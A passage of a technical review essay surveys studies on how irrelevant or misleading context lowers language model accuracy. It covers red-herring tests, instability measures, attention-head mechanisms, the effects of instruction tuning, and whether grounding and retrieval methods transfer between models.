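In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) tested whether a model that works through a problem step by step notices that a passage plays no part in the solution, using 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems and 38 models. Each problem had a version with a red herring, a passage of about 37 words that looked relevant but wasn't needed and didn't change the answer. Every model attempted every version five times.

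The red herring lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points on average and by 27.3 points in the most affected model. Of the 38 models, 37 did worse with it. The exception, Claude Sonnet 4, gained 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. Akimitsu divided the models by whether they reason before answering under default settings. The last column is calculated from the accuracy figures.

| | Models | Without red herring | With red herring | Loss in points | Share of accuracy lost |
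|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason by default | 17 | 66.5% | 55.1% | 11.4 | 17% |
| Can reason, but not by default | 16 | 54.9% | 42.1% | 12.8 | 23% |
| No reasoning mode | 5 | 44.3% | 30.4% | 13.9 | 31% |

Akimitsu concludes that reasoning ability gives no protection, because the groups' losses in points are so close. But the models with no reasoning mode had fewer right answers to lose, and they lost nearly twice as large a share of them. There were also only five of these models, so their true loss could be as much as nine points greater than that of the models that reason by default. Those that reason by default are also stronger overall, so the groups differ in more than reasoning.

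Changing the instructions given to the same model is a better test of whether spelling out the steps helps. Akimitsu asked for a complete explanation in half the trials. This raised accuracy by about six points both with and without the red herring, so the red herring still lowered accuracy by about the same amount.

In Akimitsu's graded explanations, the red herring reduced the share of responses with correct reasoning from 57.9% to 45.9%, but the final answer followed from the stated reasoning almost as often (84.6%, compared with 85.9% without it). This suggests that the models were mostly reasoning coherently from a wrong starting point, which writing out more steps doesn't fix. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, likewise found that irrelevant text in mathematics problems affects both which steps a model chooses and its arithmetic.

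When given the red herring, models that reason by default varied their answers slightly more between attempts, while those with no reasoning mode tended to repeat the same wrong answer. Asking a model the same question several times may therefore reveal some errors in the first group, but is less useful for the second.

The models' difficulty ratings did not seem to reflect the harm done by red herrings. The models rated the versions with a red herring as slightly easier, although that difference could be chance. Accuracy fell most on the problems they rated easiest, by 17.6 points, compared with 6.1 points on those they rated hardest. Part of this gap arises because the models never solved 42% of the hardest-rated problems even without the red herring, so their accuracy on those problems could not fall.

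*Lost in the Noise* shows that irrelevant text can badly distract reasoning models. When Lee and colleagues added tools and multi-step planning, performance improved on clean questions but fell below that of the plain reasoning models once the prompt contained irrelevant text. The paper doesn't settle whether reasoning protects a model from distraction, because it didn't include any models without reasoning.

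The studies also disagree about how distraction affects the length of reasoning. Lee and colleagues found that similar distractors made it longer, while Akimitsu found no detectable change. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), irrelevant context made reasoning shorter, and the models checked their own work less. That study used simple, easily recognized padding, which may explain the difference from Lee and colleagues, whose similar distractors gave the models more to examine. Because the results vary, a developer can't detect distraction from the length of a model's reasoning alone.

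### Steady averages and changing answers

Strong models can seem almost unaffected by obviously meaningless text. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of random made-up words before questions from four test sets. GPT-5.5's accuracy changed by no more than 0.9 points on any set, and GPT-5.4's by no more than 2.1.

Individual answers changed much more. When asked which of a list of vowels lacks a vertical axis of symmetry, GPT-5.4 answered "Z", which isn't a vowel. With the made-up words in front of the question, it correctly answered "E". On another question, it correctly calculated 22 ÷ 2 + 9 as 20 without the words but got 19 with them. The words contained no information that could explain either change.

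To measure such changes, Zhang and colleagues compared how often a model got each question right with and without the added words:

change on a question = share of attempts right with added words − share right without

instability = average size of that change, ignoring whether it is up or down

If the words raise accuracy by 40 points on one question and lower it by 40 on another, the average change is zero but the instability is 40. Zhang and colleagues also report the average drop in accuracy on the 10% of questions where the words did the most harm. The table gives results for MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. The models ran with reasoning turned off, except the last two, which used the lowest reasoning setting.

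| Model | Accuracy alone | Average change | Instability | Fall on worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9% | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4% | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
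| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7% | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

GPT-4.1's average accuracy didn't move at all, yet it fell by almost 20 points on the worst-affected tenth of the questions.

Some of this would happen by chance without any added text. To estimate how much, Zhang and colleagues ran each question 20 times without the words and 20 times with them, using ten different sets of words. They then simulated a comparison in which the words had no effect, by drawing both groups of answers from the runs without them. Any change in this simulation must be due to chance, so they subtracted it from the measured instability. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, the measured instability was 4.6 points, of which 2.2 were due to chance, leaving the 2.4 in the table.

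Some questions will also be in the worst 10% through bad luck alone. As a second check, the researchers used half the runs to choose the worst-affected questions and the other half to measure the fall in accuracy. GPT-5.4's accuracy still fell by 29.0 points, so bad luck alone does not explain the effect.

Reasoning helped here. Asking GPT-4.1 to think step by step cut its instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 and its fall on the worst 10% from 19.7 to 6.4. Even low reasoning sharply reduced both measures for GPT-5.4, though raising it from medium to high didn't reduce the worst falls any further.

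This fits Akimitsu's result better than it first appears. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 made almost none of the calculation errors that the made-up words had caused, but it still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule. Careful working can catch the calculation slips that made-up words often cause, but a red herring more often leads a model to set up the problem wrongly, and careful working from there still gives a wrong answer.

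### What varies from model to model

A passage about the wrong subject has almost no effect on some models but causes others to miss many questions they would otherwise answer correctly. Havaldar and Santus (2026), in *When RAG Fails to Equalize*, asked six models multiple-choice questions about roughly 2,000 public companies. The distracting passage accurately described a different company, one for which a wrong option would have been the right answer. For example, a question about Apple's industry might come with a passage about Johnson & Johnson, with health care among the options.

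The table shows the share of right answers that became wrong when the model was given such a passage. Havaldar and Santus grouped stock markets by how well each model knew their companies, and each cell gives the lowest and highest share across those groups.

| Model | Founding year | Industry | Key people | Headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0–2% | 0–4% | 1–20% | 0–6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0–17% | 0–9% | 5–28% | 0–19% |
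| GPT-5 nano | 0–31% | 0–4% | 7–27% | 1–9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64–80% | 14–35% | 44–75% | 27–69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33–79% | 14–40% | 10–42% | 4–29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39–76% | 27–57% | 24–59% | 29–49% |

Some of these rates overstate distraction, because a model that is guessing can lose a right answer by chance. Llama 3.1 8B answered only 24% to 35% of the founding-year questions correctly, which is little better than guessing among four options. But guessing can't explain Claude Sonnet 4's results on headquarters. In the markets where it did best, it answered about 98% of those questions correctly without a passage. When given a passage, it lost 27% of those right answers.

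The GPT-5 models' advantage may come partly from reasoning, since they normally reason before they answer. The prompt told all the models to reply with a single letter, so models without that step couldn't work through the question first. Because the comparison also involves models from different companies, it can't show how much reasoning contributed.

A model that ignores irrelevant passages can still be misled by false ones. Havaldar and Santus also replaced the other company's name with the name of the company in the question, which made the same passage false. GPT-5 then lost 59% to 68% of its right answers about founding years, compared with at most 2% when the passage kept its original name. GPT-5 was very good at recognizing that a passage described another company, but this didn't help when the passage named the company in the question.

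A model's resistance to distraction can also depend on the task. The red herring made 37 of Akimitsu's 38 models less accurate. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4, which was among the most easily distracted models in the company test. How models rank on one task may therefore be a poor guide to how they rank on another.

Across these studies, irrelevant text that resembles the question appears to lower average accuracy in nearly all models, at least on demanding reasoning problems. The size of the loss and the questions affected vary widely. Zhang and colleagues found that the changes in accuracy caused by made-up words on MMLU-Pro had an average correlation of 0.00 between models, where 1 would mean that accuracy rose and fell on the same questions. Noisy measurements don't explain this result, because the average correlation was 0.73 when the researchers split one model's runs in half and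 compared the halves. Each model had its own fairly stable set of vulnerable questions.

The pattern was only partly stable within a model. In GPT-5.4, random web pages, random tokens, made-up words, and earlier questions and answers affected somewhat similar sets of questions, with an average correlation of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro. Length mattered more, as the changes caused by ten tokens of made-up words had a correlation of only 0.08 with those caused by 10,000 tokens.

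Zhang and colleagues also tried to predict which questions' answers would change when text was added. Other models' judgments of whether a question was ambiguous didn't help. GPT-5.4's own uncertainty predicted changes better, since its answers tended to change more on questions it answered inconsistently without added text, but it didn't predict whether the answers would get better or worse.

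## What in a model's internals and training sets its response?

Placing the same made-up words before the same questions changed different answers in different models, so part of the cause must lie inside each model.

A language model splits its prompt into tokens and represents each token as a list of numbers, called the token's state. The model's layers, of which Llama-3.1-8B has 32, revise these states in turn. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. A head gives each earlier token a weight, known as attention, and combines information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. The model predicts the next token from the state at the last position, so a document can affect the answer only by affecting that state.

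Researchers can often read a fact from a model's internal state, but this doesn't show that the model uses the fact. To find out, they block an attention head, replace a state with one from another prompt, or push a state in a chosen direction. If the answer changes, the part they altered has a causal effect on it.

### How an irrelevant sentence weakens a right answer

*The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how adding a sentence to the prompt "The capital of Germany is" changes the score a model gives "Berlin". A sentence naming Berlin as the capital raised the score by 4.8, and one naming Munich lowered it by 2.6. An unrelated sentence, "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently", lowered it by 2.3, almost as much as the false claim. If the other scores stay the same, a fall of 2.3 divides the odds of "Berlin" by about ten.

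The sentence about computers doesn't seem to disrupt what the model knows about Germany. Across five open models, the associations that the researchers measured at the subject of the question were effectively unchanged by irrelevant text. The harm appears later, when heads gather information at the last position. To find the heads involved, Kukreja and colleagues gave each one a score:

intrusion score = average of (attention to the irrelevant text × fall in the head's support for the right answer)

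The fall is measured against the same prompt without the irrelevant text, and any rise counts as zero. The researchers call the highest-scoring heads intrusion heads. These heads add content related to computers, but that content barely reduces support for Berlin. Most of the lost support comes from the heads contributing less from the question. The loss was much smaller when measured against a prompt with neutral filler instead of one with no added text, so adding any text at all may cause some of it.

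### What blocking ten heads recovers

Kukreja and colleagues then stopped about ten heads in each model, roughly 1% of the total, from carrying supplied text to the last position. They chose the heads once, using simple factual prompts, and left out heads that also retrieve useful evidence. The table shows how much of the accuracy lost to irrelevant material this recovered on four other tasks.

| Task | Ten heads blocked | Twenty heads blocked | Last state replaced |
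|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-DC (arithmetic) | 57.3% | 28.8% | 96.7% |
| GSM-IC (arithmetic) | 58.5% | 27.8% | 108.8% |
| HotpotQA (several documents) | 48.5% | 29.5% | 85.5% |
| PubMedQA (biomedical research) | 63.3% | 35.9% | 99.3% |
| Average | 56.9% | 30.5% | 97.6% |

The set of twenty includes heads that also retrieve evidence, which probably explains why blocking more heads recovered less. For the last column, the researchers replaced the state at the last position with the state from the same prompt without the irrelevant material. The result shows that nearly all the harm passes through that one state. The replacement isn't a practical fix, because anyone who had the clean prompt could use it instead.

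The 57% average may be slightly high. In the settings where the researchers tried all three interventions, recovery on PubMedQA was 45.3%, which would lower the average to about 52%. Blocking the ten heads also doesn't always help. Eight irrelevant paragraphs cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on HotpotQA from 68% to 18%, and blocking the heads raised it to 47%. Four irrelevant paragraphs cut accuracy from 68% to 44%, and blocking the heads made no difference.

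When the supplied text contained only the right answer, blocking a related set of twenty heads lowered that answer's probability by just 1% to 2% or so of its value, compared with 7% to 17% for heads that specialise in retrieval. But most retrieval systems supply useful and useless text together. In a test with such a mixture, blocking access to all of the text made the right answer less likely in three of the five models. On PubMedQA, one extra abstract happened to raise the accuracy of Pythia, an older open model, from 62% to 66%, and blocking ten of its heads cut this to 57%. The method can't determine which text is relevant, so the text to block has to be identified some other way.

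The heads transfer well between tasks. When Kukreja and colleagues repeated the search on five other tasks, each model's new top ten shared at least nine heads with its original set. But each model needs its own search, because the heads differ between models. Even Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version, which have the same architecture, share only six of the ten.

All five models had intrusion heads, so their presence alone can't explain why irrelevant text harms some models more than others. The amount of attention these heads give to the text can't explain it either. A short irrelevant sentence drew more than twice as much extra attention from them in Qwen2.5-7B as in Llama-3.1-8B, yet on average the sentence raised the right answer's score in Qwen.

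### Where a proposed answer takes over

Unlike irrelevant text, some supplied text proposes a rival answer. To trace the effect of such text, Kawada and Kellis used 108 arithmetic problems on which Llama-3.1-8B responded differently to two wrong proposed answers, one of which was the model's own most common mistake. They copied the model's internal states between the runs for the two proposals, one layer at a time, either at the proposed number or at the position where the answer begins.

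The state at the proposed number had more influence on the answer in the early layers, and the state at the answer position had more in the later layers. Their influence was equal 79% of the way through Llama's layers and 81% of the way through Qwen3-8B's. The proposal therefore enters the answer late, after the model has begun to favour an answer of its own. Replacing the state at the answer position in any single layer reversed the model's preference on at most 19% of the problems.

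Blocking attention to the proposed number in layers 20 to 28 of Llama changed the probability of the proposed answer by a factor of about four, while blocking attention to random parts of the question changed it by less than 1%. This confirmed that the number influences the answer through attention in those layers. Blocking attention to the number in a similar band of layers in seven models removed 39% to 71% of the proposal's effect, so models from different families seem to share this mechanism.

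Llama's acceptance of a number supplied in the prompt fell from 85.7% to 33.1% when the prompt attributed the same number, in the same place, to an unrelated problem, so the model wasn't simply copying it.

These prompts are much simpler than a retrieved document. On systems of equations, the proposed answer is longer and parts of it appear again later in the prompt. Blocking attention to its original position removed only 2.5% of its effect in Llama and 24% in Qwen. Documents also tend to repeat their main claims, so blocking attention to one mention may have little effect.

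### An error signal that doesn't reach the answer

Kawada and Kellis also looked inside the model for a counterpart to the gap between judging an answer and using it. They used the last digit as a quick check on proposed answers. If the right answer is 127, for example, a proposal of 137 passes and 138 fails. They looked for a direction in the model's internal states that separates proposals that pass from those that fail.

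They could read this distinction in both models, with a readout score of 0.84 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.75 in Gemma-4-E4B, compared with about 0.47 for shuffled labels. They then pushed the states along that direction. In Gemma, this shifted the balance between the proposed answer and the true one 4.3 to 7.5 times as much as a random push of the same size. When Gemma wrote out its answers, pushing from one extreme to the other raised its acceptance of the proposed number from 37% to 53%. In Llama, the push did no more than a random one. They searched Llama's layers and found none where it had much effect.

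This is causal evidence that two models can hold similar information about a proposed answer but differ in whether that information affects what they write. The evidence concerns only the last digit, which is a partial check, and it doesn't show why the two models differ. They come from different companies and differ in design, size and training.

A model's account of its answer can also mislead anyone trying to diagnose the model. In a separate test on 60 problems, Llama labelled the proposed number correct on 58 before answering, then gave that number as its answer on 28. When the researchers replaced its internal states so that it never gave the proposed number, its verdicts before answering stayed the same, but after answering it labelled the number incorrect on all 60. The later verdict seems to follow from the answer, so it is poor evidence of what produced the answer.

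### Memory heads and context heads

An earlier paper, *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024), explained conflicts between memory and documents as competition between two sets of attention heads. It used prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?" In the later layers of two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, it identified memory heads, which recall "Paris", and context heads, which retrieve "Rome". On questions about capitals, removing context heads raised the average use of memory across eight models from 49.7% to 93.7%, and removing memory heads raised the average use of context from 50.3% to 88.8%.

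Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that the two groups of heads aren't fixed, so a model's deference might not depend simply on the balance between them. They identified the four heads in Gemma-2b whose removal did most to make the model follow a one-sentence false claim. When a coherent paragraph made the same kind of claim, removing two of those four had the opposite effect. Removing more heads didn't reliably help more. With a coherent false passage, removing the single most effective head raised the probability of the true answer from 0.03 to 0.12, removing the top three raised it to 0.24, and removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Removing an early head also changes the input to later heads, and so what they do.

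JuICE runs the model twice, recording the outputs of selected attention heads on the first run and adding scaled copies of them on the second. When given coherent false passages, Gemma-2b gave the true answer 0.2% of the time without intervention, 42.4% with Jin and colleagues' method and 73.4% with JuICE. Both methods can favour either the model's memory or the supplied context, but someone has to choose which, and neither method can determine whether the document is right.

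Li and colleagues also give a mathematical account of how training could produce heads with both roles. They consider a very small network that learns two tasks: recalling a fact about a subject, and repeating a token that followed a cue earlier in the text. In a simplified version, ordinary training builds both abilities into the same head. When a prompt calls for both at once, the recalled answer wins if:

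exp(attention to the subject) × strength of recall > exp(attention to the token to copy) × strength of copying

These strengths depend partly on how many examples of each task the network trained on, so two networks with the same design could resolve the same conflict differently if their training data differed. Real models are far more complicated, but this is a reason to expect training to matter in them too.

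### How instruction tuning changes the balance

Developers train a base model to predict text and then usually instruction-tune it by training it further on examples of requests and good responses. *Rewired or Gated* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared three small base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The prompts contained a false claim, either in a single sentence or in a coherent passage with supporting details. The table shows how often each version followed the claim, in percent.

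| Model | Sentence, base | Sentence, tuned | Passage, base | Passage, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5 | 26.3 | 98.3 | 95.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5 | 22.0 | 100.0 | 87.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0 | 36.9 | 99.7 | 99.2 |

The tuned models followed a bare false sentence much less often than the base models did, but a well-written false passage still misled them nearly every time. The two versions of each model shared eight or nine of their ten most important heads. Disabling the top five context heads reduced how often the models followed the false sentence, by 31 to 83 percentage points in the base models and by 10 to 34 in the tuned ones. Disabling random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. Tuning therefore seems to change how strongly existing heads act more than it changes which heads matter.

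Resistance to short false claims may not carry over to models in normal use. The assistants that Jeripity Venkata tested are much larger, yet they usually followed a single false sentence. Part of the difference may arise because Pandere and colleagues gave their models plain text to complete, without the formatting that marks who is speaking in a chat.

The head experiments show what those heads do. But comparing a base model with its released assistant can't show which part of the tuning changed the heads, because developers may alter the data, the training method and much else between the two versions.

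### Experiments on the training itself

Some researchers have followed or varied the training directly, which gives better evidence of cause. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025) found that models' reliance on the supplied text rose at first during instruction tuning and then fell. Scores on standard tests kept improving as this reliance fell, so a developer who watched only those scores would miss the decline.

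Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* that tuned models became worse at using information in the user's text when the prompt had chat formatting. They link this to a bias toward different speaker roles that models learn during tuning. Chat formatting can't fully explain the results from Pandere and colleagues, whose tuned models followed the text less often even without it.

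The content of the training examples also matters. In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues compared models tuned on examples that include a supporting text with models tuned on examples without one. Those tuned with supporting texts attended more to supplied evidence and grounded their answers in it better, but relied less on what they had learned in training. They also did worse on knowledge-heavy questions when given no document. This makes it more plausible that training search agents to find answers in documents contributes to their high misleading rates, although the study didn't test those agents.

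*When Long Helps Short* (2025) reports a similar trade-off for the length of the training examples. Tuning on short texts made a model rely too much on its own knowledge, while tuning on long texts made it rely too much on the supplied text. On one test of conflicting knowledge, the model tuned on short texts scored 99.8% and the one tuned on long texts scored 50%, no better than guessing. Mixing long and short examples reduced both biases. The two models were tuned on different datasets, however, so length may not be the only cause of the difference between them.

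Pretraining data probably matters too, though the evidence is only correlational. Jeripity Venkata used a subject's Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for how often a fact appeared in a model's training data. When the conversation included the model's earlier answer, each one-unit rise in the logarithm of page views was associated with 31% to 40% lower odds of following a false document. How often editors had revised the subject's data made no detectable difference. Well-known subjects may differ from obscure ones in other ways, so this doesn't prove that repetition in training lowers those odds.

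### Two models of the same size

Llama-3.1-70B and the newer Llama-3.3-70B are the same size, but they responded differently to supplied answers on some tasks. On word problems, Kawada and Kellis found that the older model adopted the proposed answer in 34,564 trials and gave its own in 20,380. The newer model split almost evenly, adopting the proposed answer in 25,322 trials and giving its own in 22,597. On arithmetic, whether a tool's wrong answer had the right last digit affected the newer model about four times as much as the older one. On the logic puzzles, both models adopted every invalid solution they had rejected.

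The newer model is more sceptical on some tasks but not others, and this kind of variation is common. Kawada and Kellis found that particular pairings of model and task accounted for 49% to 80% of the variation in how models weigh evidence, depending on the measure. In Llama-3.3-70B alone, the prior weight (the share of its earlier preference that the model keeps) ranged from 0.17 on logic puzzles to 0.64 on arithmetic.

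Size can't explain the differences between the two Llama models, so training is the most likely cause. But the comparison covers only the models' behaviour, and Kawada and Kellis didn't include either model in their steering experiments. The newer model might detect errors better, or it might give more weight to errors that both models detect.

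## Can a grounding method be scored separately from the model?

A grounding method is any technique meant to make a model base its answers on supplied evidence, such as a better search component, an instruction in the prompt, a change in how the model selects words, or extra training. Researchers who introduce one usually report how many points it added to the scores of a few models. A developer using a different model has to guess whether the gain would be similar, because two Llama models of the same size can rely on the same evidence to different degrees.

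### When one score per method is enough

In a table of models and methods, each score has four parts:

score = average + model effect + method effect + interaction

The overall average covers every score in the table. The model effect is how far a model's average across all methods lies above or below the overall average. The method effect is how far a method's average across all models lies above or below it. The interaction is the rest of the score, which is specific to one pairing of model and method. If the interaction is zero everywhere, the gap between any two methods is the same in every model, and a developer needs only one score per method.

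Here are two invented models and two invented methods:

| | No method | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 60 | 68 | 63 |
| Model 2 | 70 | 66 | 73 |

Grounding method X raises Model 1's score by 8 points and lowers Model 2's by 4, for an average gain of 2. Method Y raises both scores by 3. A ranking with one score per method would put Y first, but Model 1 does five points better with X. The method effects are only −0.5 for X and +0.5 for Y, while the interaction between method and model is 3 points, up or down, for every pairing. Choosing by the average gives Model 1 the worse method because the interaction is six times as large as the method effect.

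A single score can be useful even when a method's effect varies between models. If X added ten points to one model and six to another, and Y added three and two, X would be the right choice for both. A single score is inadequate when the interaction is large enough to reverse the choice between two methods, or between using a method and using none.

How much a method's effect varies between models depends partly on how the effect is measured. A method that halves every model's errors adds 20 percentage points to the accuracy of a model that was right 60% of the time, but only five to that of a model that was right 90% of the time. Similarly, Gemma and MedGemma had nearly the same rescue and corruption rates in Buskila's medical test, though one model's accuracy rose and the other's fell. These rates may therefore carry over between models better than accuracy gains do, but a method that lowers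 a model's accuracy still harms that model, whichever measure is used.

### Do the same passages help every model?

People who build search components usually rate passages by their relevance to the question, which assumes that a good passage is useful to any model. *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Qwen3. A passage counted as useful to a model if the model got the question wrong with no passage and right with that passage alone. The candidates were the top 20 search results and the passages human annotators had chosen.

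On Natural Questions and a set of factual questions from Bing's search logs, only about half of the human-chosen passages were useful to a given model. The passages useful to one Qwen model overlapped more with those useful to another Qwen model than with those useful to Llama. The table shows percent accuracy on Natural Questions.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
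| No passages | 36.2 | 24.7 | 30.4 | 34.5 |
| Top 20 search results | 58.1 | 58.4 | 60.7 | 64.1 |
| Human-chosen passages | 70.5 | 67.3 | 71.6 | 73.6 |
| Passages useful to that model | 80.3 | 78.6 | 80.7 | 82.2 |

The same search results raised Llama's accuracy by 22 points and Qwen3-8B's by 34. Llama was the most accurate of the four models without the results and, by a small margin, the least accurate with them. Each model did best with the passages useful to it, next best with the human-chosen ones, and worst with the passages useful to a different model. Zhang and colleagues conclude that useful passages don't transfer between models.

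This experiment doesn't support a conclusion that strong. The researchers used the correct answers to pick each model's own passages, so those passages were bound to do well. They also defined no passage as useful if the model could already answer the question, so each model's set contains nothing for the questions it knew. A second model given that set presumably had to answer those questions from memory, and it would lose points even if it read every passage as well as the first model did. The definition also explains some of the mismatch with the human choices, because the models answered 25% to 36% of Natural Questions without any passages.

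The table is decent evidence that a passage's value is mostly general, at least among these four fairly similar models, with a smaller part that depends on which model reads it. Annotators chose their passages with no model in mind, and those passages still raised accuracy by 34 to 43 points in all four models. The models' own sets added only 9 to 11 more. Zhang and colleagues also had the models pick useful passages from the search results, and each model answered best with a stronger model's picks rather than its own. Ease of reading may explain some of the part that depends on the model, since the human-chosen passages that helped a model tended to be those whose wording it could predict more easily.

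### Techniques that win on one test and lose on another

Methods that change how a model uses its passages help much less consistently across models. In CUB, Hagström and colleagues compared seven of these methods on 11 models, from GPT-2 XL to GPT-4.1. One chooses the best of 12 prompts. Another, multi-agent, has the model judge separately whether the passage is relevant and whether its own answer follows the passage, then revise the answer. A third fine-tunes the model on a mix of examples whose passages are relevant, irrelevant, conflicting or missing. Two use Jin and colleagues' method of disabling attention heads, either those that recall memory or those that read the context. The last two, COIECD and ACD, compare the model's word probabilities with and without the passage and adjust its word choice accordingly.

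A technique scored well if the model followed relevant passages, including false ones, and kept its own answer when the passage was irrelevant. On the two realistic datasets, Natural Questions and a fact-checking set called DRUID, the average gain across passage types was close to zero for every technique. Disabling the memory heads helped with conflicting passages and hurt with irrelevant ones, while ACD did the opposite. The ranking of these techniques therefore depends on the mixture of passages, even when the model stays the same.

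How much a technique helps also depends on how artificial the questions are. On CounterFact, a set of one-sentence facts, three of the techniques raised every model's score with conflicting passages to nearly perfect if it wasn't already. They brought no comparable improvement on the realistic sets. The table shows the highest-scoring pairing of model and technique for each set.

| Question set | Best with relevant passages | Best with irrelevant passages |
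|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | Qwen2.5-32B, prompting (100.0) | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, multi-agent (100.0) |
| Natural Questions | Qwen2.5-32B, fine-tuning (74.2) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, multi-agent (73.3) |
| DRUID | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, multi-agent (74.3) | Qwen2.5-1.5B, COIECD (100.0) |

The last cell is weak evidence because DRUID has only about 17 irrelevant passages. The other cells show fairly clearly that the multi-agent technique does well with irrelevant passages, while the best technique for relevant ones differs for every dataset.

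There is also some direct evidence that a method's effect depends on the model. On DRUID's conflicting passages, instruction-tuned Qwen models tended to outscore base ones, with a rank correlation of 0.40 between tuning and score. This correlation rose to 0.77 when Hagström and colleagues disabled the context heads. With passages that contained the right answer, disabling the heads moved the correlation from −0.19 to −0.72. The intervention therefore seems to have affected tuned and base models quite differently, though correlations don't measure the difference in points.

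Hagström and colleagues didn't estimate the interaction between technique and model, and their averages wouldn't be enough to do so. They ran each technique only on compatible models, so two techniques' averages can cover different models, and a gap between the averages may partly reflect differences between those models. Careless tuning is a less likely explanation for the lack of a winner, because they searched for good settings on each set separately.

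### One change to the prompt, three related models

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) provide a cleaner test in *What Counts as Evidence?* because they gave the same additions to three related models. They wrote 500 fictional scenarios. In the relevant ones, two sources disagree, and one has been correct in seven of eight past reports while the other has been correct in four of eight. They then swapped the two records and measured how far each model's choices moved toward the source that now had the better record. The shift is 100 percentage points for a model that decides purely on track record and zero for one that ignores it.

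They first ran this on 13 models without any additions. When asked directly, most of the stronger models correctly identified the source with the better record at least 98% of the time. But on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios, the swap moved choices by 0 points for Qwen3.8-27B, 6.3 for GPT-5.4, 33.0 for Claude Opus 4.7, 88.3 for Kimi-K2.6 and 100 for GPT-6 Sol.

The researchers then tried to make three Qwen models rely more on track records. They first restated the relevant facts in prose, then organised them by source, and finally added a general rule for weighing evidence. The table shows how many points each step added to the effect of the swap, relative to the previous step.

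| Step | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restate the facts | −0.2 | +24.6 | +9.0 |
| Organise them by source | 0.0 | −0.4 | +4.2 |
| Add a weighting rule | +0.4 | +39.2 | +47.2 |

Reorganising the facts had little effect. Restating them had a large effect on one model, some effect on another and none on the smallest. The two larger models are the same size and come from the same developer, yet the 95% intervals for their gains from restatement, 21.0 to 28.4 and 6.0 to 12.0, don't overlap. The smallest model did respond to the weighting rule, under which its sensitivity to whether two reports came from independent evidence rose from 36.2 to 58.2 points.

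One result follows the same pattern as method X. Restating the facts also changed how much the order of the reports in the prompt affected the answer. This unwanted order effect fell by 35.2 and 23.4 points in the two larger models but rose by 9.7 points in the smallest, and all three intervals exclude zero. A developer trying to reduce order effects would therefore restate the facts for the larger models but not for the smallest.

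Much of that fall did not depend on the facts. When Zhang, Jiang and Lu instead added irrelevant text of the same length, the order effect still dropped from 41.8 to 16.0 points in one of the two larger models and from 26.7 to 11.7 in the other. Without this control, they would have credited the restatement with an improvement that irrelevant text also produced.

None of these figures measures accuracy, because the scenarios with conflicting sources have no correct answer. When the prompt included a verified record of what had happened, all three models were 100% accurate under every version of the prompt. A test made up of such questions would have shown no difference between the methods or between the models.

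### From lost passages to wrong answers

Search components seem the easiest grounding methods to score separately, since they finish their work before the model reads anything. *RAGFlip* (Irankhah and Arif, 2026) examined replacing BM25, a standard keyword search, with each of three newer components that use neural networks. Every replacement found relevant passages for more questions overall, but failed on some questions where BM25 had succeeded. On Natural Questions, with ten passages per question, the replacement E5 gained 1,422 questions and lost 63.

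Even when no model reads the passages, these scores apply only to the collection they were measured on. On Natural Questions, E5 lost fewer of BM25's successes than BGE, another replacement for BM25. On financial questions, E5 lost more than BGE, and the difference was clear when each retriever returned 20 or 50 passages.

Irankhah and Arif then checked whether a lost passage leads to a wrong answer. For the HotpotQA questions on which a replacement had lost the relevant passage, they had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer twice, once with BM25's ten passages and once with the replacement's. The table combines the results for the three replacements. The comparison group is the same number of cases in which both BM25 and the replacement had found something relevant.

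| | Relevant passage lost | Relevant passage kept |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 424 | 424 |
| Right with BM25's passages | 79 | 105 |
| Of those, wrong with the replacement's | 76 | 20 |

Only 18% of the losses turned a right answer wrong, because the model had already been wrong in 345 of the 424 cases. In the 79 cases where it had been right, it went wrong 76 times without the passage. The damage from the same search failure therefore depends on how many of the affected questions the model could answer beforehand, and a better reader could lose more right answers.

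The model may not be the cause of all 345. HotpotQA questions need facts from more than one document, but Irankhah and Arif counted a search as successful if it found one relevant passage. BM25 met that standard on 6,484 of the 7,405 questions but found every relevant passage on only 2,432. Many of the questions may therefore have been unanswerable from the passages even before the replacement. The experiment also used only one small reader and had no closed-book run, so the 18% figure can't be generalized to other systems.

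### How far one test of a model carries over

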